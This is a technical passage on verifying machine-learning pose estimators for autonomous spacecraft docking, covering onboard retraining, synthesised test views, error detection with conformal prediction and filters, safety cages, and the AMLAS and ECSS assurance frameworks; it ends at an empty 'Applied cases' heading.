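In *Online Supervised Training of Spaceborne Vision during Proximity Operations*, Park and D'Amico (2023) ran a small network and a navigation filter on both sequences. The filter uses the keypoints and their uncertainties to track the relative orbit, orientation and rotation rate, and it adjusts how much weight it gives its motion model as measurements arrive.

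They then used the filter to improve the network during the run. After every tenth image (once every 50 seconds), the software projected the keypoints into the image using the filter's current pose estimate and trained the network for one step to predict those positions. To imitate weaker networks, they stopped the initial training after as few as 5 of the planned 30 passes through the synthetic images.

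Training during the run reduced the filter's average errors over the second orbit in both sequences, and did so consistently for networks with more than eight initial passes. In ROE1, a network with ten initial passes and this extra training had about the same rotation error on laboratory images as the fully trained network had on synthetic images without it. But an error in distance along the camera's line of sight remained, especially in ROE1. A test of two orbits is too short to show whether such an error would eventually spoil the training.

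The method also requires the filter to have converged before training starts. If the filter had locked on to a flipped orientation, the network would be trained on that error, as can happen in self-training. A project using this method would need evidence of how it performs when training starts from a wrong filter estimate as well as from a correct one.

Much of the rendezvous remained simulated. The orbital motion was computed, and the laboratory version has diffuse light but no direct sun lamp. Park and D'Amico also assumed a smooth handover from far-range navigation and accurate knowledge of the servicer's own orbit and attitude. Most importantly, the camera followed a fixed path. If the filter's estimate drifted, the next image still came from the planned position, so tests on SHIRT cannot reveal the steering problem in the example above.

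### Making new views for a closed-loop test

A closed-loop test has to produce each image after the controller has moved the servicer. A detailed renderer can do this if the simulation stops its clock for each image. If the flight computer is running in real time, the clock can't stop, and a renderer that takes several seconds per image is too slow. A robotic laboratory gives real images in real time, but it is laborious to set up and can only reach certain poses.

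*Enabling Robust, Real-Time Verification of Vision-Based Navigation through View Synthesis*, which reports research at the European Space Agency, describes a compromise called VISY-REVE. It transforms an existing labelled image whose view is close to the one required. The faster of its two methods treats the scene as flat and warps the whole image at once. The more accurate one uses a 3D model to find the depth of each pixel, moves the resulting points to the new pose, projects them back into the image and fills small gaps from neighbouring pixels.

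Some changes of view are much easier to make than others. Rotating an image about the camera's line of sight reveals nothing new, whereas turning the target sideways brings hidden surfaces into view. VISY-REVE therefore measures the distance between two views as

$$D = \frac{|\theta|}{\pi}\left(1 - \left|\frac{2|\phi|}{\pi} - 1\right|\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the rotation between them and $\phi$ the angle between the rotation's axis and the line of sight. A rotation about the line of sight has $\phi = 0$ and gives $D = 0$. For a sideways turn, $\phi = \pi/2$ and $D = \theta/\pi$, so a turn of 4.3° gives about 0.024.

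The developers replaced real dataset images with synthesised ones 10,000 times per dataset to find how far an image can safely be transformed. They ran a keypoint network on the synthesised images and required its keypoint error to stay below 1% of distance with about 99.7% confidence. The table compares the largest permissible $D$ for the more accurate method with the largest gap between views in each dataset.

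| Dataset | Largest $D$ that meets the 1% limit | Largest gap in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SPEED+ (rendered images of Tango) | 0.024 | 0.0045 |
| ESA-Airbus (laboratory images of Envisat) | 0.087 | 0.31 |
| SwissCube (rendered images) | 0.001 | 0.0071 |

Only SPEED+ has images close enough together to synthesise every orientation within the limit. The ESA-Airbus set has no views from near the target's poles, and SwissCube appears so small in its images that even slight distortions disrupt the keypoint network.

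The method cannot change the lighting, which is a serious limitation for docking. In a real approach, shadows move gradually and can cause the same error for many seconds. Neighbouring orientations in a random dataset may have quite different lighting, so the shadows in a synthesised approach could change abruptly. That would break up runs of bad estimates and make the estimator look safer than it is. The developers recommend keeping the light in a similar position throughout the dataset. They also masked out the backgrounds in their 10,000-image tests, so those results don't cover errors caused by the Earth in the background.

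VISY-REVE is therefore most useful for checking that the network, filter, controller and flight computer work together at full speed, and for finding steering problems under fixed light. The paper demonstrates a synthesised trajectory only qualitatively, by making small deviations from an existing one, and gives no failure rate for closed-loop docking.

### A test campaign from rendering to orbit

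A project can combine these methods so that each stage tests something the previous stage only simulated. The numbers below are illustrative and based on the sample approach from 20 m to 1 m.

The campaign starts with rendered closed-loop approaches. Each run has a new starting position, Sun direction, target spin and surface appearance, and the simulation includes camera and computer delays. At a closing speed of 0.05 m/s, an approach lasts 380 seconds and uses 380 images at one per second. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in the simulated conditions requires about 3,000 approaches without a failure, or 1.14 million images. At the 8 seconds per image that Schubert and colleagues reported, one rented processor would take about 106 days and cost roughly $2,900. Twenty processors would take less than a week.

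Some extra runs should start with a deliberately wrong filter estimate, such as the target flipped by half a turn or placed 10% too far away. These runs don't count towards the failure rate, because their starting errors are artificial. They show whether the software recovers and, if it doesn't, how long the spacecraft continues towards the target before anything stops it.

In the second stage, the team replaces simulated parts with hardware. First the flight computer processes rendered or synthesised images in real time, which exposes late estimates and wrong time stamps. Then a real camera photographs a moving mock-up in a robotic laboratory, while the software's commands determine how the robots move. The orbital motion and the thrusters are still simulated, and a lamp simulates the Sun. If the laboratory is too short for the whole approach, the team has to test the approach in sections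 and include the change of scale between them.

Fifty successful laboratory runs would show only that fewer than about 6% of such runs fail, so this stage can't establish a low failure rate. Its main purpose is to check the simulation. The team should repeat each laboratory run in the renderer, with the same path and light, and compare how the errors develop over time. The team could choose half of the runs at random and half from the rendered approaches that came closest to failing.

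The third stage is a trial in orbit. It needs an independent reference, such as a lidar or a cooperative target with markers, that is several times more accurate than the limits being tested. At 10 m, a limit of 1% is 10 cm, so a reference with an error of 2 cm would be adequate. At first, the servicer steers using the reference, and the estimator's results are only recorded. This produces the labelled sequence that Black and colleagues found lacking, without letting a bad estimate endanger either spacecraft.

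| Hold point | What steers the servicer | Condition for moving closer | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m, first visit | Reference sensor | Estimator's errors match the predictions through a full change of Sun angle | Move outside the 200 m zone |
| 20 m, second visit | Estimator, supervised by the reference | Servicer holds position inside the corridor | Reference takes over and holds at 20 m or withdraws |
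| 10 m and 5 m | Estimator, supervised by the reference | Both agree within the accuracy limits, with no long runs of errors | Return to 20 m |
| 1 m | Estimator, supervised by the reference | Estimates remain accurate when only part of the target is visible | Return to 5 m |

The retreat must not depend on the estimate that triggered it. The servicer can back away along the camera's line of sight using only the target's direction, which a camera measures much better than distance and which doesn't change if the orientation estimate is flipped. Engineers still have to check that the resulting orbit won't bring the servicer back towards the target. A servicer approaching at 0.05 m/s that takes 2 seconds to detect a problem and then brakes at 0.01 m/s² travels about 23 cm before it stops. The last decision to retreat must therefore be made further from the target than that, with a margin for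 the error in distance.

One successful trial provides almost no evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But it can test whether the earlier stages predicted flight correctly if, before launch, the team records the errors it expects at each distance and Sun angle. If the errors in orbit fall outside the predicted range, the thousands of rendered approaches are no longer good evidence for the flight system, even if the servicer docks. The team would then use the new flight images to find the cause, correct the simulation and repeat the affected runs before attempting another approach.

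## Detecting unreliable estimates on board

During a real approach the servicer has no ground truth, so its software cannot calculate the error in an estimate. It can only check for warning signs: keypoints that are inconsistent with one another, network output that indicates high uncertainty, an estimate that differs sharply from the navigation filter's prediction, or a conflicting measurement from another sensor. Each check misses certain faults, and a supervising program still has to decide whether the servicer continues, holds its position or retreats.

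### Whether the keypoints fit one pose

The first check projects each 3D keypoint back into the image using the pose estimated by PnP, then measures its distance from the network's prediction. This takes almost no extra computation. With 11 keypoints, a misplaced one usually has a noticeably larger error than the rest. If the network places one antenna tip 40 pixels from its true position and the other ten keypoints within 2 pixels, RANSAC can find a pose that fits the ten and discard the tip. The software rejects the whole estimate if too few keypoints fit.

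The estimator built by Black and colleagues for the Cygnus cargo vehicle has more redundancy. Its network predicts each of 20 keypoints from 196 places in the image, so RANSAC has 3,920 predictions to choose from. But they all come from one pass through one network, so many of them can be wrong in the same way.

The check is weak when few keypoints are available. Three keypoints supply six equations for the six unknowns, so a pose that fits them perfectly often exists even if all three are misplaced. The check also misses any error that moves all the keypoints consistently, such as a flip on a nearly symmetric target or the distance error caused by a 3D model of the wrong size.

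### Predicting the error of an estimate

Black and colleagues added a second network that predicts the average keypoint error. The software draws the target's silhouette at the estimated pose and blacks out the image outside it. The resulting cut-out contains the whole spacecraft if the pose is right, but empty space or only part of the spacecraft if the pose is badly wrong. The second network learned to predict the error from such cut-outs, and the software rejects an estimate when the predicted error exceeds 20 pixels in a 224 × 224 crop.

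On synthetic images, this check rejected 18% of the estimates and reduced the mean rotation error from 25.96° to 6.45°, a much larger improvement than on the flight photographs. The synthetic result is probably optimistic, because Black and colleagues chose the threshold on the same images and apparently trained the second network on them too. The silhouette also does little to reveal the half-turn errors that were common in flight, because a flipped pose produces almost the same outline.

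Another approach, called Monte Carlo dropout, is to switch off parts of the network at random and measure how much its output changes. Agrawal, Jones and Akella applied it to a newer keypoint network for Cygnus in *Uncertainty Quantification of a Machine Learning-Based Pose Estimation Measurement Model*. In their preferred version, each pass sets about 5% of the values in the keypoint layers to zero. They ran 250 synthetic images through the network 300 times each. Wide scatter in a keypoint's position between passes indicates that the network has not learned that keypoint well, and the points near the ends of the solar panels were among the worst.

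The scatter understated the error. On a single image, the predictions varied by about 4.4 pixels horizontally and 1.8 vertically, but the root-mean-square error was 7.8 pixels. Part of the error was therefore probably the same in every pass, so it did not add to the scatter. Over all 250 images, the errors had standard deviations of 11.2 pixels horizontally and 13.7 vertically.

Agrawal and colleagues gave these larger values to a navigation filter as a fixed noise level, so dropout sets how much weight the filter gives the network's estimates in general and does not flag individual images. On 25 synthetic approaches, the filter's bounds on orientation error were still narrower than the spread of its actual errors. They also warn that the method may work poorly on images unlike the training set, which is where a servicer would need it most. The method would also be slow in flight. At 24 milliseconds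 per pass, the speed Park and D'Amico measured for a small network on a small board, 300 passes take 7.2 seconds.

### Conformal prediction

Neither of these methods guarantees how often the true value will lie within the predicted error. Conformal prediction does, provided that the calibration images represent the images the network will process. It uses labelled calibration images to turn the trained network's output into a region that contains the true value with a chosen probability, without changing the network. Heng Yang and Marco Pavone developed a version for object poses in general, which Chenni and colleagues tested on SPEED+.

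The method first gives every calibration image a score. For keypoint $k$, let $y_k$ be the true position in the image, $q_k$ the network's prediction and $p_k$ its confidence, which is the height of the heatmap's peak after scaling the heatmap to add up to 1. The score is

$$s = \max_k \; p_k \lVert y_k - q_k \rVert.$$

Suppose an image has three keypoints with confidences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and errors of 3, 6 and 20 pixels. The products are 2.4, 3.0 and 2.0, and the score is the largest, 3.0. The 20-pixel error doesn't set the score because the network gave that keypoint a low confidence. If the first keypoint had been 10 pixels off, the score would have been 8.0. A high score therefore means that the network gave high confidence to at least one keypoint with a large error.

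The next step is to set a threshold $\tau$. With $n$ calibration images and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, $\tau$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest calibration score. For 999 images and a miss rate of 10%, this is the 900th smallest score, since $1{,}000 \times 0.9 = 900$. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than $\tau$.

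In flight, the software doesn't know the true keypoints, but it can work backwards from the threshold. If the score is at most $\tau$, each true keypoint lies within a disc around its predicted position, with radius

$$r_k = \frac{\tau}{p_k}.$$

With a threshold of 4 pixels, a confidence of 0.5 gives a disc with a radius of 8 pixels, which is 2.7 cm at 10 m for a focal length of 3,000 pixels. A confidence of 0.1 gives a radius of 40 pixels. Because the score depends on the worst keypoint in the image, the 90% applies to all the discs together.

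Finally, the discs define a set of possible poses:

$$S = \left\{ (R,t) : \lVert \pi(R X_k + t) - q_k \rVert \le \frac{\tau}{p_k} \text{ for every } k \right\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the camera projection used in PnP, and $X_k$ is the keypoint's position on the target. The true pose is in the set exactly when every true keypoint is in its disc, so the set also contains the true pose with at least 90% probability. To explore the set, the software picks three keypoints at random, draws a point from each of their discs, solves for the pose and keeps it if all the other keypoints project into their discs. It then averages the poses it keeps to get the estimate. Sometimes no pose places every keypoint in its disc, and the software can report the empty set as a warning.

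The guarantee requires the calibration images and the flight image to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. In practice, they have to come from the same distribution. The domain gap breaks this condition, so thresholds set with synthetic calibration images are likely to be too small for real images.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all images. If 80% of images are easy and the set contains the truth in 98% of them, it can reach 90% overall while containing the truth in only 58% of the difficult ones. A servicer that spends its final approach in difficult light would get the 58%. The 10% of misses allowed could also all be orientation flips. A miss rate of 1 in 100,000, the sample limit on flips, would need at least 99,999 calibration images, because with fewer the required position in the ranking of scores would be past the largest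 one.

### Calibrating for laboratory images

Chenni and colleagues measured how much the guarantee weakens when calibration images are synthetic and test images are laboratory photographs. They then tried using CycleGAN, an image-translation method, to make the calibration images look like the photographs. The labels stay valid as long as the translation changes only the spacecraft's appearance and not its shape or position. This adjusts the threshold without changing the network.

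The table gives results for two specified levels of coverage, the share of images whose pose set contains the true pose. A silent failure here is a non-empty set that omits the true pose.

| Specified coverage | Test images | Calibration images | Actual coverage | Empty set | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Lightbox | Synthetic | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| 90% | Lightbox | Translated | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
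| 90% | Sunlamp | Synthetic | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 90% | Sunlamp | Translated | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| 70% | Lightbox | Synthetic | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| 70% | Lightbox | Translated | 92.1% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| 70% | Sunlamp | Synthetic | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |
| 70% | Sunlamp | Translated | 87.9% | 9.0% | 3.1% |

A second translation method, DUNIT, which treats the spacecraft separately from the background, changed coverage by at most half a percentage point. Silent failures stayed at or below 3.3% with translation, across both methods and all settings compared, but reached 43.5% with synthetic calibration.

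The silent failures are less dangerous than the 43.5% figure suggests, because a set counts as one even if it excludes the true pose by a tiny margin. At the 70% level, synthetic calibration produced discs with a median radius below 4 pixels in the example images, so a keypoint 5 pixels out of place could cause a silent failure. The pose estimates were about as accurate as those from translated calibration, with scores of 0.081 and 0.082 on lightbox images. With an average score of 0.081, fewer than 16% of the images can have had rotation errors of 30° or more. Most of the silent failures were therefore poses with error bounds that were too narrow, which is still a problem because a filter would give such estimates too much weight.

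The remaining 3% may matter more. With calibration on translated images, coverage of the lightbox set hardly changed between the two levels, even though the 90% level allows much larger discs. Chenni and colleagues suggest that most images score well below the threshold, while on a small fraction the network fails so badly that none of the thresholds is large enough. At the 95% level, calibration on translated images fell slightly short, with coverage of 94.5% on lightbox and 93.7% on sunlamp. Calibration on synthetic images met the target, with 96.6% and 96.8%, so a project that tested only this level would not have noticed the problem with synthetic calibration.

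Better coverage also made the pose sets much larger. In the example images at the 90% level, the median disc radius was about 11 pixels with synthetic calibration and 86 to 111 pixels with translated images. At a focal length of 3,000 pixels, 100 pixels correspond to 33 cm at 10 m. Because the estimate is an average over these wide discs, its median rotation error rose to 2.3° to 2.6°, well above the sample requirement of 1°.

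Chenni and colleagues recommend permitting a moderate miss rate. At the 70% level, the median disc radius was only 26 to 29 pixels, and CycleGAN calibration still covered 92.1% and 87.9% of the images. But they needed labels for the laboratory images to measure this coverage, and a mission that specified 70% could not assume 92% coverage in orbit.

Translation also does not restore the formal guarantee. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of scores on translated and real images, the coverage is at least

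$$1 - \alpha - d_{TV}(P,Q),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any range or set of scores. A difference of 0.05 would lower a guaranteed 90% to 85%. The formula also means that translated images don't have to look exactly like real ones, as long as the network makes similar errors on them. But measuring $d_{TV}$ requires labelled images from orbit.

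The translation software also needs unlabelled images from the test domain. Before launch, a mission would have to use photographs of its own mock-up, so the threshold would suit the conditions in that laboratory. Coverage could fall again under conditions missing from those photographs, as it did when a threshold calibrated on synthetic images was applied to photographs.

### Rejection by the navigation filter

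The navigation filter can use earlier images to judge a new one. It forecasts where each keypoint should appear and calculates the difference $\Delta$ between the measurement and the forecast. It then compares this difference with $S$, the covariance matrix that describes how large the difference should normally be:

$$d^2 = \Delta^\top S^{-1} \Delta.$$

The filter in Park and D'Amico (2022), *Adaptive Neural Network-Based Unscented Kalman Filter for Spacecraft Pose Tracking at Rendezvous*, rejects a measurement if its $d^2$ exceeds the limit that 99% of correct measurements should fall within. For the two coordinates of a keypoint, the limit is 9.21. Suppose a keypoint is 6 pixels to the right of its forecast position and 3 pixels below it, and the expected standard deviation is 2 pixels in each direction. Then $d^2 = 9 + 2.25 = 11.25$, so the filter rejects the keypoint. With a standard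 deviation of 3 pixels, $d^2$ would be 5 and the filter would accept it. If the filter rejects every measurement in an image, it relies on its forecast until the next image.

Park and D'Amico tested this on the laboratory version of SHIRT. In ROE1, where the target stays about 8 m away, single-image estimates had an average rotation error of 17.2°. They ran the filter 1,000 times with simulated errors in the servicer's knowledge of its own orbit and attitude, and the filter's average rotation error over the second orbit was about 1.1°. The test does not separate the effect of rejecting bad measurements from the effect of averaging good ones.

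Rejecting measurements can also keep a filter's estimate wrong. With a fixed allowance for errors in its motion model, the filter rejected so many ROE1 measurements that it failed to converge during the first orbit. Adjusting the allowance during the run made it converge much faster. A long run of rejections can therefore mean that the filter is wrong rather than the network, so the supervisor should treat it as a fault. Park and D'Amico also started the filter from the network's estimate on the first image, so a flipped estimate there could make the filter lock on to the wrong pose.

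The filter's main weakness is that it cannot detect a steady error. If the network places the target 10 cm too far to the left in every image, the filter's estimate also moves 10 cm to the left, and the difference between measurement and forecast averages zero. A slowly growing error is just as hard to detect. Suppose glare adds 1 mm of sideways error per image, while the difference between measurement and forecast is expected to have a standard deviation of 2 cm. No single image comes near the rejection limit, but after 100 images the error is 10 cm, the entire sideways tolerance at contact. The filter treats the change as real movement, and the controller moves the servicer off the axis to correct for this apparent movement.

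### Comparison with a second sensor

The software can detect a steady error in the camera's distance estimates by comparing them with those from a sensor that works differently. Suppose that at 10 m the random error is 10 cm for the camera and 2 cm for a lidar. The difference between their estimates should have a standard deviation of about 10.2 cm, so a limit of three standard deviations on a single comparison flags differences above 31 cm and misses a steady error of 10 cm. But if the errors in different images are independent, averaging 100 comparisons reduces the random part to about 1 cm, which makes the 10 cm error detectable. The filter can't detect this error from the camera alone because it has no outside reference for the average.

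Alignment error between the two sensors also affects the comparison, and averaging doesn't remove it. A simple rangefinder measures the distance to whichever surface its beam hits, so the software needs the target's orientation to convert this to the distance to the target's origin. If the two sensors disagree, the software can stop the approach, but it needs a third measurement or a person on the ground to identify which sensor is wrong.

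A second camera running the same network is a weaker safeguard, because the same misleading shadow may appear in both images. Comparing two outputs of one network has a similar weakness. The outputs share an encoder and an image, so saturated pixels or an unfamiliar surface can affect both. Even so, Park and D'Amico found that the errors of SPNv2's keypoint and direct-pose heads were only weakly correlated on lightbox images, so using both outputs protects against some failures of either head.

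The table shows whether each check would probably detect five faults, assuming the second sensor is a lidar that measures only range.

| Fault | Keypoint fit | Predicted error | Filter forecast | Lidar range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One keypoint far out of place | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Sudden orientation flip | No | Rarely | Yes, if the filter was right before | No |
| Orientation flip from the first image | No | Rarely | No | No |
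| Distance always 5% too long | No | No | No | Yes |
| Steady sideways error caused by a shadow | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |

A flip that is present from the first image can pass all four checks. A scanning lidar measures the target's shape, so it would help if that shape were clearly asymmetric. Otherwise, the servicer has to find a feature that appears on only one side, or wait at a hold point while an operator compares the drawn keypoints with the image.

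### The safety cage

A warning is only useful if the servicer responds to it. ECSS advises projects to run machine-learning models inside a "safety cage". In a docking system, this can be a small conventional program that runs alongside the estimator, compares a few quantities with fixed limits and can override the controller. Engineers can review and test such a program with ordinary methods because it contains no learned weights. It limits how far the servicer can continue on bad estimates, although it does not make the estimates more accurate.

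For the sample approach, the cage could allow the servicer to keep closing while it has a recent accepted estimate, its sensors agree and it is inside its approach corridor. If any of these conditions fails, the servicer stops closing and holds. If the problem persists for a few seconds, or the servicer crosses the abort corridor, it retreats. The hold must be short because the servicer relies on the filter's forecast during it. If the estimated sideways speed is wrong by 1 cm per second, a 10-second hold adds 10 cm of position error.

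The cage must also tolerate some false alarms. The sample requirement lets the software reject up to 5% of good estimates, and an approach with one image per second has 380 images. If a single rejection triggered a retreat, practically every approach would end in one. If rejections were independent, about 59% of good approaches would end in a retreat when two rejections in a row triggered it, and about 4% when it took three. Difficult views cause rejections to cluster, which raises these shares. But close to the target, the servicer may not have three seconds to wait, since the longest tolerable run of bad estimates at a range of 1 m was 2.4 seconds. A faster image rate would give the cage more estimates to judge within that time, although consecutive images would often fail together.

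If the safety cage takes the distance from the navigation filter and the filter overstates it by 10%, the cage will apply every limit that depends on distance too late. It therefore needs some information that doesn't come through the network, such as lidar range or the movement calculated from accelerometers and thruster firings. The team should also test the cage with plausible but wrong estimates, because obviously wrong ones are the easiest to stop.

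### Retraining in orbit

Detection does not correct the network's errors. Another option is to retrain the network once the servicer has images of the real target. Park and D'Amico did this kind of retraining on SHIRT, using labels calculated from the filter's pose estimate. With one training step after every tenth image, a sequence of 2,371 images produces 237 updates, each of which can change all of the network's weights. A servicer that did this in orbit would use 237 new versions of the network, but engineers would have verified only the original.

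Retraining also weakens the onboard checks. A conformal threshold is calibrated on the errors of the old weights, so it no longer applies. The filter rejects measurements that differ too much from its forecast, but retraining fits the network to the filter's estimates even when they are wrong. If the filter has a steady distance error of 10 cm, the network can learn to reproduce it, and its measurements will then match the forecast more closely than before.

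Park and D'Amico propose several safeguards:

- Engineers train the network on heavily altered synthetic images before launch and validate it on laboratory images, so that its first estimates in orbit are good enough to start the filter.
- Retraining starts only after the filter has converged, and the filter rejects outlying measurements before it calculates the labels.
- The servicer's view of the target changes between training steps. To collect varied views, the servicer can fly around the target on a path that stays clear of it even if the thrusters stop working.

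After training the network on SHIRT, Park and D'Amico tested it on SPEED+ lightbox images to check whether it had forgotten other views. Its errors stayed about the same, and its rotation error fell after training on ROE2, which shows the target from more directions. This is encouraging, although SHIRT and SPEED+ show the same mock-up. The training labels did not reflect the filter's uncertainty, because the software drew equally sharp blobs for good and poor estimates. Park and D'Amico intend to improve this.

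A project could reduce the risk by using the verified weights for control while a retrained copy runs in parallel, with its outputs only recorded. The ground team would then repeat the original tests on the copy, set new rejection thresholds and approve the change while the servicer waits at a distant hold point. This replaces hundreds of unreviewed updates with one that the team can verify. The last few metres leave no time for such a review, so the weights should stay frozen from the final hold point to contact.

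## Assembling and judging the assurance case

Before a servicer's trial in orbit, the project has a hazard analysis, a list of operating conditions, test scores on several kinds of image and records of simulated approaches. An assurance case connects them in an argument that starts with a claim, such as "the estimator meets its safety requirements in the stated conditions", and splits it into smaller claims until each is supported by a document that a reviewer can read. Many teams draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of diagram symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. If an assumption proves false, the reviewer can trace which claims depended on it.

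### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method, AMLAS, supplies template arguments for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages. The team fills the blanks in each template with its own documents. It does this alongside development, so it can return to its data or requirements after a failed test. The table applies the stages to a docking estimator.

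| Stage | Claim | Evidence from a docking project | Usual weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The estimator satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment | Hazard analysis, description of the servicer, operating conditions | A hazard or condition missing from the lists |
| Requirements | The accuracy and robustness limits capture those safety requirements | Error budget, expert review, simulated approaches with errors at the limits | An average score that hides rare or repeated errors |
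| Data | The images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Counts for each condition, label checks, comparisons of renderings with photographs | Relevance to images taken in orbit |
| Model learning | The development process was sound and the chosen network passes internal tests | Log of designs, settings and results | Settings tuned on the test images |
| Verification | The network meets the limits on images that played no part in development | Independent synthetic and laboratory tests, proofs where feasible | Too few independent trials, almost none with flight images |
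| Deployment | The network still meets the limits on the flight computer, and the system copes if an assumption fails | Repeated tests with the compressed weights, closed-loop runs, monitoring plan | No ground truth in orbit |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that must detect stop signs. The detector has to find a sign within 80 m in 95% of frames, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. The second stage replaces these limits with a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a standard score that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The team then has to show that meeting the single limit also meets the three original ones.

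A docking project would face the same problem if it set a limit only on the pose score. Limits of 1% of range for distance error and 1° for rotation error add up to a score of about 0.027, but an estimate with a 2.7% distance error and no rotation error would also pass at that score. Setting a separate limit for each error avoids the problem.

At the data stage, the example requires images from every feasible combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed levels give up to 1,728 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector fails on fewer than 1% of images in each of the 1,728 would take about 517,000 images in total, with no failures. The example also allows images from a different camera, on the grounds that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. This argument would be too weak for docking, because a small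 error in focal length changes every estimated distance.

Paterson and colleagues recommend an "adversarial mindset" for the verification stage, with extra images of realistic but difficult cases. A docking team would therefore need one test set concentrated on difficult views to find failures, and another that follows the expected mix of conditions to estimate how often failures occur. The difficult set would overestimate the failure rate for the mission as a whole, and the representative set might contain too few difficult views to reveal the failures they cause.

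Monitoring after deployment can reveal errors in the first stage. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer diagnosis tool that correctly flagged a case but marked too little of the tissue. The team reopened the hazard analysis because it had not included this failure. A servicer may make only a few approaches, so its operator has far fewer chances to discover a missing hazard than a hospital whose tool processes many cases.

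AMLAS organises the evidence but does not set a pass mark, and completing all six stages does not make an estimator safe. The open questions listed by Paterson and colleagues include how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify data criteria in terms of safety. The method also covers only the learned component, so it has to fit into a wider safety case for the spacecraft.

### Criticality under the European standards

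ECSS assigns a software function a criticality category based on the worst effect of its failure and on whether a "compensating provision" limits that effect. The provision can be hardware, other software or an operating procedure.

| Worst effect | Example | No compensating provision | With a compensating provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of life or of a system | A | B |
| Critical | Loss of the mission | B | C |
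| Major | Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor | Minor degradation of the mission | D | Not listed separately |

The *Machine learning handbook* of November 2024 covers categories B to D. ECSS treats a collision with the target as catastrophic in its rendezvous example. An estimator whose errors could cause a collision, with nothing to compensate for them, would therefore fall into category A, which the handbook does not cover.

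A safety cage can lower the estimator to category B, but if the cage is software, it becomes category A itself. ECSS recommends against using one learned model to compensate for another, so a second network that predicts the first one's errors might help the servicer but shouldn't justify the lower category. An operator's decision at a hold point can count as a procedure, but not in the last metre, where the servicer may have only seconds to react.

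The compensating provision also has to be independent in practice. In the rendezvous example, a Kalman filter, a common navigation filter, calculates the interval in which the network's next distance estimate should fall. An estimate outside that interval raises an alarm, and the servicer can fall back on other sensors or move away. But the filter can't detect a steady error in the measurements it uses, so a reviewer should check whether those measurements come from the same network before accepting category B. For that category, ECSS also advises running the network and the cage on hardware that shares as little power, memory and data wiring as possible.

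### What the handbook advises

The ECSS handbook gives different advice for real, simulated and laboratory data. For real data, it mainly covers gaps and labels. For simulated data, it focuses on how well they represent reality, and says the differences from real data are hard to quantify even with a detailed simulator. Laboratory data come from real equipment but lack effects of the space environment, such as temperature changes. The handbook also mentions a possible "Data Readiness Review", a formal checkpoint at which the project assesses its data before choosing a model.

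The two sources of guidance conflict on the use of altered copies of images. ECSS says they should never enter the test set, but Paterson and colleagues allow them in the verification data when nobody can obtain real images of a difficult case. A docking team could satisfy the purpose of both by keeping altered laboratory photographs in a separate set and reporting the score on that set separately. The altered images could then reveal a weakness without changing the main result.

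The handbook lists several methods for testing the model alongside the ordinary test set, including unfamiliar images, added noise, deliberate attacks and formal proofs. It also describes neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test image activates. However, a varied set of easy images might activate every neuron without testing any dangerous views.

Another suggested test flips bits in the stored weights to imitate radiation damage. One flipped bit can change a 32-bit floating-point weight from 0.5 to about $10^{38}$. Tests of image accuracy would not cover this fault, so the project needs to run the bit-flip test separately and check whether the servicer detects the corrupted output.

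ECSS recommends a failure modes and effects analysis to decide what the safety cage must handle. The analysis lists the ways each function can fail and traces the consequences through the system. The failure categories for learned software include a function that doesn't run, gives a wrong result or runs at the wrong time, as well as inputs and outputs with the wrong value or format. For a pose estimator, these could be a missing pose, an orientation flip, a late estimate and a quaternion in the wrong component order. Engineers can do this analysis before anyone has trained the network, because it depends on how the parts of the system connect.

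ECSS advises the operator to log the model's inputs and outputs after launch, watch for changes in them and keep the original model available for investigation. Storage and bandwidth are limited, so the team has to decide before launch what to record. With only a log of poses, engineers could see when an estimate jumped, but they would probably need the image to find out why.

### The missing standard

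Because the handbook contains guidelines, a project can't cite it as a set of requirements it has met. ECSS plans to fill this gap with a standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, *Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation*. The standard was already on the October 2024 chart (ECSS, 2025). A chart from a year later marked it as in production or planned (ECSS, 2025), and in mid-2026 it was still absent from *Space engineering*, ECSS's list of published engineering standards. That list includes the general software standard, which was revised in April 2025.

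ECSS is also restructuring its whole system of standards to separate requirements from acceptable ways of meeting them and from explanatory guidance. It planned to release the new edition, Issue D, in early 2026 but now plans to do so at the end of 2026. The separation could suit machine learning, because a requirement to show that test data cover the operating conditions could stay in force while the recommended methods change. For now, a project has to agree on its own acceptance criteria with its customer and safety authority, and record which editions of the standards apply.

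NASA's general software requirements, NPR 7150.2D (2022), classify software by its purpose. Human-rated space software is Class A, and software for uncrewed spacecraft is normally Class B. These classes therefore do not correspond to the ECSS categories with the same letters, which depend on the severity of a failure and the available protection. NASA decides separately whether software is safety-critical.

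For safety-critical software, NASA requires tests to show that every condition in every decision can independently affect the result. Such testing is valuable for the safety cage and the PnP solver, but code coverage of any kind gives almost no evidence about the trained weights. ECSS said in 2024 that other space agencies, such as ESA, had not finalised standards for qualifying AI, and that projects had to define their own. The established code requirements in both systems therefore do not specify how much image evidence is enough for a pose estimator.

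### Applied cases

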